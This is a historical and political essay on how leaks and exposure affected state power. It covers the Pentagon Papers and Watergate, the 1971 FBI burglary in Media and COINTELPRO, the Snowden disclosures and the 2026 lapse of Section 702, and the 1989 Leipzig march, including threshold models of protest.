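Most of the change in opinion came before the leak. The leak could have contributed to the five-point rise in 1971, but a yearly average doesn't separate the months before June from those after. A month before publication, a different poll had already found that 71% of respondents called the war a mistake and 58% called it immoral, according to *How Richard Nixon's obsession with Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers sowed the seeds for the president's downfall* (2021), an article in The Conversation by a historian at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. If the documents had then changed many minds, Gallup's figure should have been higher by January 1973.

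When Gallup polled adults on 25–28 June, after nearly two weeks of litigation, only 57% had heard of the articles. Of those, 58% thought the newspapers were right to publish and about 30% thought they were wrong (Gallup, 2021). So roughly a third of all adults knew about the articles and approved of their publication.

People who had followed the war closely already suspected much of what the Pentagon Papers showed. The Washington Post wrote in a 17 June editorial that the story was "not new in its essence" but that the proof was new. For example, a senior Pentagon official had written in 1965 that 70% of the American aim was to avoid a humiliating defeat, and 10% was to give the South Vietnamese a better life.

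The press historian in Nieman Lab says that Ellsberg accelerated the turn against the war, but he cites no polls, and Gallup's figures make a large effect unlikely. The leak may have done more to damage trust in presidents. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told him on 14 June that ordinary people would find the papers "gobbledygook" but would conclude that they couldn't trust the government. Gallup's question about whether the war was a mistake doesn't measure that distrust, and Watergate soon gave people much stronger reasons for it.

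### The course of the war

Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that publication of the papers had little or no effect on the rest of the war. American troops had been leaving Vietnam since 1969 and continued to leave after the leak, while Nixon continued the bombing. The United States signed a peace agreement in January 1973, and the Vietnamese fought on until April 1975.

There is slightly better evidence that the articles affected Congress. Nixon and Kissinger wrongly assumed that the leaker had timed publication to influence a Senate vote on the McGovern–Hatfield amendment, which would have required withdrawal from Vietnam. The Senate rejected that amendment on 16 June. Six days later, it passed a milder one calling for withdrawal within nine months if North Vietnam released American prisoners, but House and Senate negotiators later removed the deadline. The articles may have won over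 a few senators, though pressure for a withdrawal date had been growing for more than a year.

Laird later told Rudenstine that he was glad the papers had come out because they strengthened his case for leaving Vietnam faster. Mitchell, however, remembered Laird warning in 1971 that publication would damage national security. Even if Laird's version is right, he wanted a faster withdrawal before the leak, and it is hard to show that any troops came home sooner because of it.

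### The Plumbers and the fall of Nixon

While the administration was prosecuting Ellsberg that summer, Nixon approved a secret White House team, the Special Investigations Unit, nicknamed the Plumbers because it was supposed to stop leaks. In September 1971 men working for two of its members, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, broke into the Los Angeles office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. They were looking for material to discredit Ellsberg and found none. Nine months later Hunt and Liddy organised the break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in Washington, where police caught the burglars.

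Ellsberg and Russo went on trial in January 1973, with Ellsberg facing up to 115 years in prison. In April prosecutors told the judge about the burglary at the psychiatrist's office. The court also learned that the FBI had recorded Ellsberg on a warrantless wiretap of Halperin's telephone and that the records had disappeared. On 11 May the judge dismissed all the charges because of the government's misconduct.

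This is an example of backfire, in which a state loses more support through repression than it gains in control. The injunction put a story that had been attracting little attention on front pages, and the burglary meant to ruin Daniel Ellsberg led to the dismissal of the charges against him. Neither effect depended on the documents containing anything damaging about Nixon. Their secrecy also mattered little to national security. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, later admitted that he had never seen "any trace of a threat" to it from their publication, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

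The reaction may also have helped bring down Nixon, depending on what he was covering up after the Watergate arrests. There is still no evidence that he ordered that break-in, but he had approved the creation of the Plumbers and demanded action against Ellsberg. The historian in The Conversation argues that Nixon paid hush money to hide the crimes against Ellsberg as much as Watergate. On this view, the first burglary made the second far more dangerous to him, because anyone who confessed to Watergate could lead investigators to the crimes against Ellsberg and from there to the president.

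The same article cites Larry Berman's *No Peace, No Honor* (2001), which argues that Nixon planned to resume bombing in 1973 if South Vietnam was in danger, and that Watergate sapped his resolve. In June 1973 Congress passed a ban on further American military action in Indochina, and Nixon was too weak to veto it. If Berman is right, Ellsberg helped end the war, but in a way he could not have planned. This effect is much less certain than the dismissal of the charges against him, because it depends on the leak having caused Watergate and Watergate having prevented the bombing.

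Ken Hughes, who studies presidential tapes, traces Nixon's downfall back to the 1968 election in his book *Chasing Shadows* (2014), which Forslund (2015) reviews in *Other Things To Hide*. As a candidate, Nixon had secretly urged South Vietnam to stay away from peace talks that might have helped his opponent. From his first month in office, he tried to collect every government document on the subject. He came to believe, apparently wrongly, that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a file on it. He also feared exposure of his secret bombing of Cambodia, and the FBI had been tapping Halperin's telephone since 1969 because of a press report about the bombing.

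Hughes's evidence explains why Nixon reacted so violently to a history of other presidents' mistakes. It also suggests that the leak was more a trigger than a root cause, since another leak might have provoked the same reaction. Nixon's fear had some basis. UMass Amherst, which holds Ellsberg's archive, says that he also leaked a 1969 policy paper from Nixon's own White House, and that it worried the administration more than the Pentagon Papers did. Without Ellsberg, Nixon would still have had secrets to hide and a habit of wiretapping. But he probably would not have had Hunt and Liddy working on burglaries for the White House in 1971, and the same scandal seems unlikely without them.

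### What the leak depended on

Above all, Ellsberg needed access to the study. No outsider could have reconstructed it, and few insiders could get a copy, so the leak began when Halperin chose to trust him. Ellsberg then used a Xerox machine to copy what he had only been allowed to read, which let him keep the material and supply it to one newspaper after another.

Ellsberg also needed newspapers with enough money and independence to resist the government. The Times could pay staff to study the documents for three months and find new lawyers when its old firm dropped it. Together, the newspapers could reach the public almost as well as the White House could, although the government was far ahead in force and surveillance. The case therefore fits the weaker claim about parity, that somebody must match the state in some respect. Ellsberg could have done little with his copies alone, as the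 refusals of McGovern and the other senators show.

Finally, people on both sides obeyed the courts. The Times stopped publishing the papers when Gurfein told it to, and Nixon let it resume when the Supreme Court ruled. But the Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Said to Reveal Nixon Break-In Order* reports that on the day of the ruling, the White House taping system recorded him ordering a break-in at Brookings. There is no evidence that anyone carried it out. In 1973 Ellsberg's freedom depended on government lawyers who told the judge about the burglary of his psychiatrist's office, though they must have known that it could ruin their case.

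## Leaked surveillance files: the FBI in 1971 and the NSA in 2013

In March 1971, three months before the first article on the Pentagon Papers, eight opponents of the Vietnam War burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, copied many more files and gave them to journalists. Both agencies worked to uncover other people's secret plans, but neither discovered these plans in time to stop them. New limits on surveillance followed both leaks, though the agencies kept or regained some of the powers they valued most.

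### The burglary in Media

William Davidon, who taught physics at Haverford College, suspected that the FBI was filling the peace movement with informers, and he wanted proof. He recruited seven people to burgle an FBI office. Among them were John Raines, a professor of religion; his wife, Bonnie, who ran a day-care centre; and Keith Forsyth, a taxi driver who taught himself to pick locks. They watched the building for weeks to learn when the office emptied and when police cars passed. Bonnie Raines got inside by posing as a student researching jobs for women at the FBI. She saw no alarm, and the filing cabinets were unlocked.

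The burglars chose 8 March, the night Muhammad Ali fought Joe Frazier, hoping the neighbours would be following the fight on the radio. Forsyth couldn't pick one of the locks, so he forced a different door. Four people then went in, according to HeinOnline's *COINTELPRO* (2026), and carried the files out in suitcases. The FBI put up to 200 agents on the case and tried to trace the burglars' photocopies to a particular machine, much as Soviet investigators did with typescripts. It closed the investigation in 1976 without identifying anyone for certain. Most of the burglars named themselves in 2014.

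The group sorted what it had taken and published a tally. About 40% of the documents concerned political surveillance, including more than 200 cases on left-wing or liberal groups and two on right-wing ones. Another 14% dealt with draft resistance and desertion, and 1% with organised crime. The burglars chose these categories themselves, and the files came from a single office, in a suburb with several colleges, that may not have been typical. But some documents were revealing on their own. One memo recommended more interviews with dissenters, to make them think there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Other documents described how postal workers and switchboard operators helped the FBI watch Black students.

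Davidon's group posted copies to Senator George McGovern, Representative Parren Mitchell and reporters at three newspapers. Both politicians handed theirs to the FBI. The attorney general asked the Washington Post not to publish, but the Post ran the story on its front page on 24 March, and other newspapers followed.

### The routing slip

One stolen document was a routing slip, a form listing who in an office should receive a paper. It was headed "COINTELPRO – New Left" and came with a magazine article on student protest that agents were to send anonymously to college administrators. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Activists Raid FBI Office in Media, PA*, the word "COINTELPRO" appeared in no other stolen document, and nobody who saw it knew what it meant.

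J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended COINTELPRO on 28 April, seven weeks after the burglary. Today in Civil Liberties History's *FBI Director Hoover Terminates Illegal COINTELPRO Program* attributes his decision to the break-in. That fits the reason his subordinates gave, which was to protect sensitive techniques. He still allowed for similar operations case by case, and Senate investigators later found a few, including one in which the FBI gave a reporter damaging material about one of Ellsberg's lawyers.

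Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC, saw the slip in 1972 and asked what COINTELPRO was. When the government wouldn't tell him, he sued under the Freedom of Information Act, a 1966 law that lets anyone request federal records. He obtained the first papers on 6 December 1973. Requesters have to describe the records they want, and until the burglary no outsider had known the name to ask for.

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", had run since 1956. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a report by Senate investigators, describes five campaigns, against the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacists, Black nationalists and the New Left. The FBI had approved 2,370 actions. Agents contacted targets' employers, spread hostile rumours and tried to provoke violence between the Black Panthers and rival groups. In a related effort in November 1964, the FBI mailed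 Martin Luther King recordings from hidden microphones, along with a letter that he read as an invitation to kill himself.

### From COINTELPRO to new laws

Officials credited the burglars with exposing all this. William Saxbe became attorney general in January 1974 and set up a committee to review the programmes. In a prepared answer now in the Ford Library, he said that the programmes had come to light after the burglary in Media. The chairman of a House subcommittee on civil rights also traced the subcommittee's interest in the FBI's conduct to the stolen files.

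The burglars deserve less credit for the large Senate inquiry that followed. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, had revealed in January 1970 that the Army was spying on civilians, and Watergate had made Congress more willing to investigate presidents and their agencies. The immediate trigger was a New York Times article of 22 December 1974 about the CIA's spying on Americans. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a committee under Frank Church of Idaho. Congress would probably have investigated the agencies without the burglary, but its staff would have known less about what to look for in the FBI's files.

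The Church Committee could demand documents and had enough staff to read them, so it could do analysis that neither Davidon's group nor any newspaper could. Its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* alone fill 989 pages. The committee found that many illegal or abusive operations ended only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. This is unusually good evidence that exposure works, because the investigators could check the dates against the agencies' own records. It also supports Sharp's view that power can work without anyone using it, since the threat of exposure was sometimes enough to end an operation.

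Edward Levi, Saxbe's successor, issued guidelines for the FBI in 1976. To open a full domestic security investigation, agents now needed specific facts suggesting that a person or group was involved in violence and breaking federal law. By the Justice Department's count, open investigations of this kind fell from more than 21,000 in mid-1973 to about 600 in September 1976. Some of the fall came before the guidelines, so they can't account for all of it.

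In October 1978, more than seven years after the burglary, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The law created a secret court and required the government to show that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent before wiretapping for intelligence inside the country. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that people saw the law partly as a reaction to the abuses revealed in the 1970s.

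### What Snowden copied

Snowden was 29 and worked at an NSA site in Hawaii. He had been a system administrator, a job that requires broad access to move and back up files. He used a cheap web crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, to automate much of his search of the NSA's network. The Hawaii site did not yet have software that might have detected the unusual downloads. He contacted journalists using freely available encryption software, then told his supervisor that he needed medical leave and flew to Hong Kong on 20 May 2013.

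In 2016 the House intelligence committee said Edward Snowden had taken more than 1.5 million documents. Snowden disputed the committee's account, and journalists appear to have received far fewer. The Guardian's editor told the British Parliament that his newspaper had about 58,000 files and had published about 1% of them. Even 58,000 files on paper would be far more than four people could carry in suitcases, as burglars did at the FBI office in 1971.

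The first article appeared in the Guardian on 5 June. Over the next five months, it and other newspapers revealed several programmes:

- The NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, including the numbers, times and durations but not what people said.
- Through PRISM, it obtained emails, files and other data from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple.
- With its British partner, GCHQ, it tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad.
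- It worked to weaken commercial encryption.

Some members of Congress already knew about the phone records, because the reforms of the 1970s had led to permanent intelligence committees. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was wrong but didn't correct it publicly because the information was classified. The committees couldn't inform the public unless someone was willing to break the rules.

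### What changed after 2013

The 2013 leak also removed a legal obstacle. In February of that year the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that it affected them. The Guardian's first article included a court order demanding call records from a branch of Verizon, and the American Civil Liberties Union, a customer of that branch, sued within a week. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, did not authorise the collection. The Act covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the judges did not accept that everyone's records could be relevant. They did not decide whether the collection was constitutional.

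The relevant part of the Act expired a few weeks later, so reformers only had to block a simple renewal. On 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with phone companies and let the NSA request those connected to a specific number or other search term. It also required officials to review the surveillance court's important opinions for publication. Bulk collection ended that November. The replacement still produced 151 million records from 42 targets in 2016, because it covered people who had called a target and everyone those people had called. The NSA later found that it had received records it was not entitled to, deleted what it had gathered and stopped using the system. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

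The end of the programme clearly checked the NSA, but perhaps without much loss to the agency. An independent federal privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no case where the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. The Associated Press later reported that some NSA officials had wanted to drop the programme before the leak because it cost too much and produced too little. Their proposal had not reached the agency's director, who would probably have rejected it. Without Snowden, the NSA might eventually have ended the programme, but nobody outside would have learned what it had done.

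The Austrian law student Max Schrems used the disclosures to challenge the transfer of Europeans' data to the United States. The European Union's highest court struck down one transfer agreement in October 2015 and its replacement in July 2020, largely because Europeans lacked adequate protection from American surveillance. Washington added safeguards and a complaints procedure, and the EU approved a third agreement in 2023. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, ruled in 2021 that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception had violated privacy. It did not forbid bulk interception itself, which Parliament had already allowed under a new law in 2016. The rulings led to better safeguards, but both countries continued the surveillance.

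Technology companies could act without waiting for a court. Google encrypted the links between its data centres, and WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in 2016, so it could no longer read its users' messages. Clapper said that year that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years. His estimate is only a rough guide, because he had an interest in stressing the damage and companies had commercial reasons to encrypt anyway.

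Unlike most of the legal reforms, encryption protects foreigners as well as Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Signal, an encrypted messaging service, responded to a criminal subpoena by giving prosecutors only the dates an account was created and last connected. Companies can still hand over records of who connected and when, and cloud backups if they hold the keys.

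### Section 702

The legal basis for PRISM, Section 702 of FISA, grew out of an earlier exposure. After September 2001, President George W. Bush had the NSA intercept some communications between the United States and other countries without the orders FISA required. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, and Congress then authorised a version of the practice, temporarily in 2007 and through Section 702 in 2008. Exposure can therefore lead to a law that makes the exposed activity easier to defend.

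Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to the surveillance court, which can approve them for up to a year but doesn't approve individual targets. The government then orders companies to hand over the communications of foreigners it believes are abroad. If one of these foreigners writes to an American, the government gets that message too, and the FBI can later search for the American's name without a warrant.

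Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant for such searches failed in a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). The renewal law that year tightened the FBI's search rules but required more kinds of companies to help with collection. The government reported 89,138 targets for 2013 and an estimated 349,823 for 2025, nearly four times as many.

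Limits on the FBI's searches have had more effect. Its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI statistics in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 had documented more than 278,000 improper searches, some for people involved in racial-justice protests or the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The 2015 law had made it harder to keep such opinions secret, so Snowden may deserve some indirect credit for the fall. But the law depends on officials obeying it. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the government was almost two weeks past the legal deadline for declassifying another opinion.

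Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, thirteen years and a week after the first Snowden article. In April, Republicans who wanted stronger privacy protections had blocked longer renewals, and Congress had passed two short extensions, the second for 45 days (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). Many Democrats then withdrew their support because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to run the office of the director of national intelligence temporarily (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 198 votes to 218 (Homeland Security News Wire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026).

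The collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until they expire. The court last approved the procedures on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours a warrant requirement, so the agencies can continue collecting until March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies stopped cooperating.

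Unless Congress renewed Section 702, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target after March. In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Others wanted to add the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met, as *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, favoured acting quickly because he expected the next Congress to insist on "a very different 702". As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

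The expiry of Section 702 could become the largest limit on surveillance to follow from the Snowden disclosures, but by late 2026 it had stopped little surveillance. It also resulted in large part from a dispute over an appointment. Officials have a stronger case for this programme than they had for collecting phone records. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). Outsiders can't verify how much of that material is important or whether other sources could replace it.

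### Which reforms lasted

The reforms varied a great deal in how easily someone could reverse them, and this explains much of what happened to them.

| Reform | Who could reverse it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI guidelines, 1976 | Any later attorney general | Successors loosened them in 1983, 2002 and 2008 |
| Court order for each target, 1978 | Congress | Still the rule inside the United States, but not for foreigners abroad under Section 702 |
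| End of bulk phone records, 2015 | Congress | Still in force |
| European rulings on data transfers, 2015 and 2020 | Negotiators, by adding safeguards | A third arrangement has allowed transfers since 2023 |
| Wider encryption, from 2013 | Companies, or a law that compels them | Still widespread |

Levi's guidelines weakened fastest because Congress never made them law. In 2002 the attorney general let FBI agents attend public meetings without suspecting a crime, and in 2008 another let them open "assessments" of people without any factual basis for suspicion. FISA's requirement of individual orders has no expiry date, so it has stayed in force through every fight over Section 702. But Bush secretly bypassed it for years, which shows that even a permanent law protects people only if someone can discover when the government breaks it.

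Expiry dates, by contrast, have helped critics of surveillance, because a president can veto a new restriction but can't renew an expiring power without Congress. The 2015 deadline gave reformers leverage over the phone records, and the 2026 deadline let members of Congress with quite different complaints join to block the renewal of Section 702.

The 1971 burglars probably did more to stop government abuse at home than Snowden did. The FBI used COINTELPRO to try to break up lawful political groups, and ended it within weeks of the burglary. Snowden revealed more, and to a worldwide audience, but courts or Congress had approved much of what he revealed, so exposure alone was less likely to make officials stop.

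### Making files harder to copy

After the Media burglary, Hoover closed about 100 of the FBI's small offices and tightened security at others. These measures made sense against burglars but offered less protection against insiders, whose numbers grew. After 2001, agencies shared intelligence more widely to avoid missing plots, and by 2012 about 1.4 million people held top-secret clearances. Sharp argued that more extensive control requires more helpers, and each additional helper might also leak.

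President Obama had ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programmes in 2011, after an Army analyst, Chelsea Manning, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two people for some sensitive administrative tasks, restricted removable drives and said it would cut its system administrators by 90%. In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not carried out all its new security measures or effectively reduced the number of people with special access. The same year, the FBI arrested another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, who had been taking secret files home for about two decades.

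Monitoring has been more useful for identifying leakers after a leak than before one. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor, printed an NSA report on Russian interference in the American election and mailed it to The Intercept. When a reporter there showed the agency a copy, investigators found that only six people had printed the report and that Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The FBI arrested her two days before the article appeared.

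## Leipzig 1989: a filmed march and the East German security police

In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people, or one for every 180 citizens. The historian Jens Gieseke puts the Soviet ratio at about one to 600. Yet on 9 October that year some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the government, and thousands of police and soldiers let them pass. Two men filmed the march from a church tower, and West German television showed their footage the next evening. East Germany's leader lost power eight days after the march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month after it.

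Political scientists who compared East German areas with and without Western television found no sign that it spread the revolt, though many accounts credit it with doing so. The march had succeeded before any viewer saw the film.

### The Stasi

The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, worked for the Socialist Unity Party (SED), which had ruled East Germany since 1949. Besides its staff, the Stasi had about 189,000 informers, who reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes relatives. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argues that the number was closer to 110,000, partly because the usual count includes people who only lent the Stasi a room for meetings. Even by his count, staff and informers together made up more than 1% of the population.

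Stasi officers opened letters, tapped telephones and wrote down what they learned. The surviving files fill about 111 kilometres of shelves. Officers could quickly find a named person's file through card indexes. But most of the material was on paper, so they could not quickly search all the files for, say, everyone who had begun to lose faith in the Party.

From the 1970s the Stasi relied less on prison and more on what it called *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". Officers spread rumours about their targets, blocked their careers and set their friends against one another, much as the FBI did in COINTELPRO. These methods attracted less attention abroad than trials did, which mattered because the government wanted Western loans and recognition.

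Siegbert Schefke, one of the two men who filmed the march, lost his job as a building engineer and was officially unemployed, according to Culture.pl. His memoir, *When Fear Changed Sides*, describes how he and nine friends founded the Environmental Library in September 1986, in two mouldy basement rooms in East Berlin that a pastor lent them. They stocked West German newspapers and passed on what they learned. In November 1987 the Stasi raided the library, seized its duplicating machines and arrested several people. Supporters held vigils, West German reporters covered them, and the authorities released the prisoners within days.

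### The march

Since the early 1980s, a small congregation had met every Monday at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered there, some with banners calling for "an open country with free people", according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Western reporters were in town for a trade fair and filmed Stasi men tearing the banners down. A week later Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary. Many of those who stayed joined the Monday protests, which had grown to perhaps 20,000 people by 2 October.

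People had good reason to expect violence on 9 October. In June the East German parliament had endorsed the Chinese government's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square. On 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, police beat and arrested demonstrators in several cities. A Leipzig newspaper had just printed a letter from a factory militia commander ready to defend socialism "with weapon in hand". Hospitals cleared wards and prepared extra blood, as Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* recounts. Employers and schools warned people to stay out of the centre, and *9 October in Leipzig* records rumours of tanks and an order to shoot. Historians have found no written order to fire on the crowd.

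That evening the marchers left the churches, filled the square and walked round the ring road chanting "No violence!" Most accounts put their number at 70,000, but the historian Mary Sarotte, writing in Time, says there were at least 100,000. Both figures are estimates of a moving crowd in the dark, but even the lower one is more than three times the previous Monday's turnout.

### From the church tower to the evening news

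After the trade fair, the authorities kept Western camera crews out of Leipzig, so pictures had to come from East Germans. Schefke had hardly used a video camera, but he had already arranged for diplomats to carry tapes to West German stations. Roland Jahn, a dissident expelled from East Germany in 1983 who now worked in West Berlin television, supplied him and his friend Aram Radomski with equipment. The camera was a consumer model sold in West German shops, but the two men risked long prison sentences by using it.

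Stasi officers were watching Schefke's flat in Berlin, so he left over the roofs. He and Radomski drove to Leipzig, where Hans-Jürgen Sievers, pastor of the Reformed Church beside the ring road, let them use the church tower. They lay among the pigeon droppings and filmed the marchers below.

In Leipzig, the two men gave the cassette to Ulrich Schwarz, East Berlin correspondent of the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Schwarz took it across the border to Jahn in West Berlin. Diplomats had carried some of the earlier tapes. ARD, one of West Germany's two main public broadcasters, showed the pictures on 10 October and attributed them to an Italian camera crew to protect the men who had shot them.

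Schefke and Radomski could hardly have found a better way to reach East Germans than West German television. Between 85% and 90% of East Germans watched it regularly, and they preferred it to their own. The state had far more force and surveillance than its opponents, but ARD reached more people inside East Germany than the state did.

Sarotte argues that people throughout the country learned from the pictures that the regime was retreating, which their own media would not have reported. More of them then found the courage to protest in their home towns. In her view, such reports helped hasten the end of the dictatorship.

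### Why nobody fired

About 8,000 police, soldiers, militiamen and Stasi officers stood ready in Leipzig. The Party leadership in Berlin had told local officials to prevent any disturbance but had given no clear instructions for a crowd of this size. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting Party chief in Leipzig, therefore had to choose between letting the march go ahead and starting a battle on his own responsibility.

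Hackenberg telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, who promised to call back. While Hackenberg waited, he and the local police chief ordered their men to pull back and act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz rang, the marchers had gone most of the way round the ring road, and he approved the orders. Krenz later claimed credit for the peaceful outcome, but the sequence of calls suggests he only accepted it.

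The local Party was also divided. Without asking Berlin for permission, three of its district secretaries had joined a pastor, a cabaret performer and the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm and dialogue, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. This was a mild defection, since the secretaries still called themselves socialists and stayed in their posts, but it showed the crowd and the police that some local leaders did not want a fight. Some members of the factory militias had also refused to turn out. Militiamen came from local workplaces, and many must have expected to know people in the crowd.

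The size of the crowd made an attack much harder. Police could surround a few thousand people and arrest those at the front, as they had done earlier in the autumn. With nearly nine marchers for every man on duty, the commanders could probably have cleared the streets only by shooting. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) quotes a Stasi member who said he and his colleagues were "more afraid of the people than the people had reason to be" of them.

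Soviet policy had changed too. In June 1953 Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising. In 1989 the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in the country, but Gorbachev's government kept them in barracks and advised the East Germans not to use force, according to the National Security Archive (2009). Without those troops, East German leaders had to rely on their own men, whose loyalty they had never tested against such a crowd.

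It is hard to rank these causes. Soviet restraint applied to the whole country, but police had beaten people in Berlin two days earlier, so it can't explain Leipzig by itself. The number of marchers and the hesitation of local officials better explain what happened that evening. The film doesn't explain it, because the two men were recording a retreat that commanders had already ordered or were about to order.

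### How a protest can grow suddenly

The Leipzig crowd grew from 1,200 to 70,000 people in five weeks, although few people can have changed their political opinions that quickly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter offered one explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she expects to gain more than she loses by joining in, and so joins.

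Suppose ten people are deciding whether to march. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be marching before they join, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 goes out alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one marcher and joins, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well. This continues until all ten are marching.

Suppose the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes. The first person still goes out, but everyone else needs to see at least two marchers, so nobody follows. Turnout falls from ten to one, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

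More generally, let *F*(*n*) be the number of people with thresholds of *n* or less. When people can see *n* marchers, *F*(*n*) people are willing to march, so the crowd grows as long as *F*(*n*) is greater than *n* and stops growing when the two are equal. In the first group *F*(1) is 2, so one marcher becomes two, but in the second group *F*(1) is 1, so the crowd stays at one marcher.

Real people are less predictable than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make a group's behaviour less sensitive to such small differences. Suppose one of the two people with threshold 2 in the second group joined on impulse after seeing a single marcher. The other would then see two marchers and join, and the remaining seven would follow in turn.

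*Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) used thresholds to explain why the revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise. People had hidden their real opinions, which Kuran called preference falsification, and this made the governments look invincible even to those who disliked them. Each protester made it a little safer for the next to be honest. Kuran cited a poll from early 1990 in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5% had expected it.

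On Kuran's account, the 9 October march mattered because it showed how many people were unhappy, and because the lack of shooting showed that marching was less dangerous than most had feared. The lower danger would reduce thresholds for joining even among people who had always known that their neighbours complained. About 120,000 people marched in Leipzig the following Monday.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, emphasised learning rather than hiding. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 and grouped them into five cycles. In her model, people have different experiences of the regime and use turnout to judge how bad it is for everyone else. They compare the crowd with what they expected, so 5,000 marchers can have a large effect if people expected 500, but very little if they expected 50,000. They discount known radicals, who would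 march anyway, and become convinced that something is badly wrong when ordinary, moderate people join.

Both theories fit the autumn of 1989, but partly because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. If the protests had died out on 2 October, a theorist could have said that too few people had low thresholds. The theories are better at explaining why a sudden collapse is possible than at showing that a particular broadcast or march caused one. Showing a cause requires comparing people who saw the news with people who didn't, and East Germany's geography made that comparison possible.

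### Television and support for the regime

Hills and distance kept West German television signals out of most of the Dresden district, in the south-east, and parts of the north-east. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this difference in reception to test whether Western television made young East Germans less loyal. Their data came from a survey of 3,564 people, with an average age of 23, that a state youth institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. The institute handed out unmarked questionnaires in groups and collected them in a sealed urn so that people would feel safer answering honestly.

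A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, because people who already disliked the government might have chosen to watch more. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared places. In the Dresden district about a third of the respondents ever watched West German television, while in the other seven districts nearly everyone did. They then divided the difference in average support between the two areas by the difference in viewing:

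effect of television = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

This gives the effect on people whose viewing depended on where they lived. On a four-point question about feeling attached to East Germany, the effect was 0.22 points in favour of the state. Since the viewing shares differed by about two-thirds, that implies a gap of roughly 0.14 points between the two areas. When Kern and Hainmueller controlled for age, sex and parents' occupations, television still raised support by 0.19 to 0.26 points on three such questions. People who could watch Western television were therefore somewhat more supportive of the regime, although most scholars had assumed the opposite.

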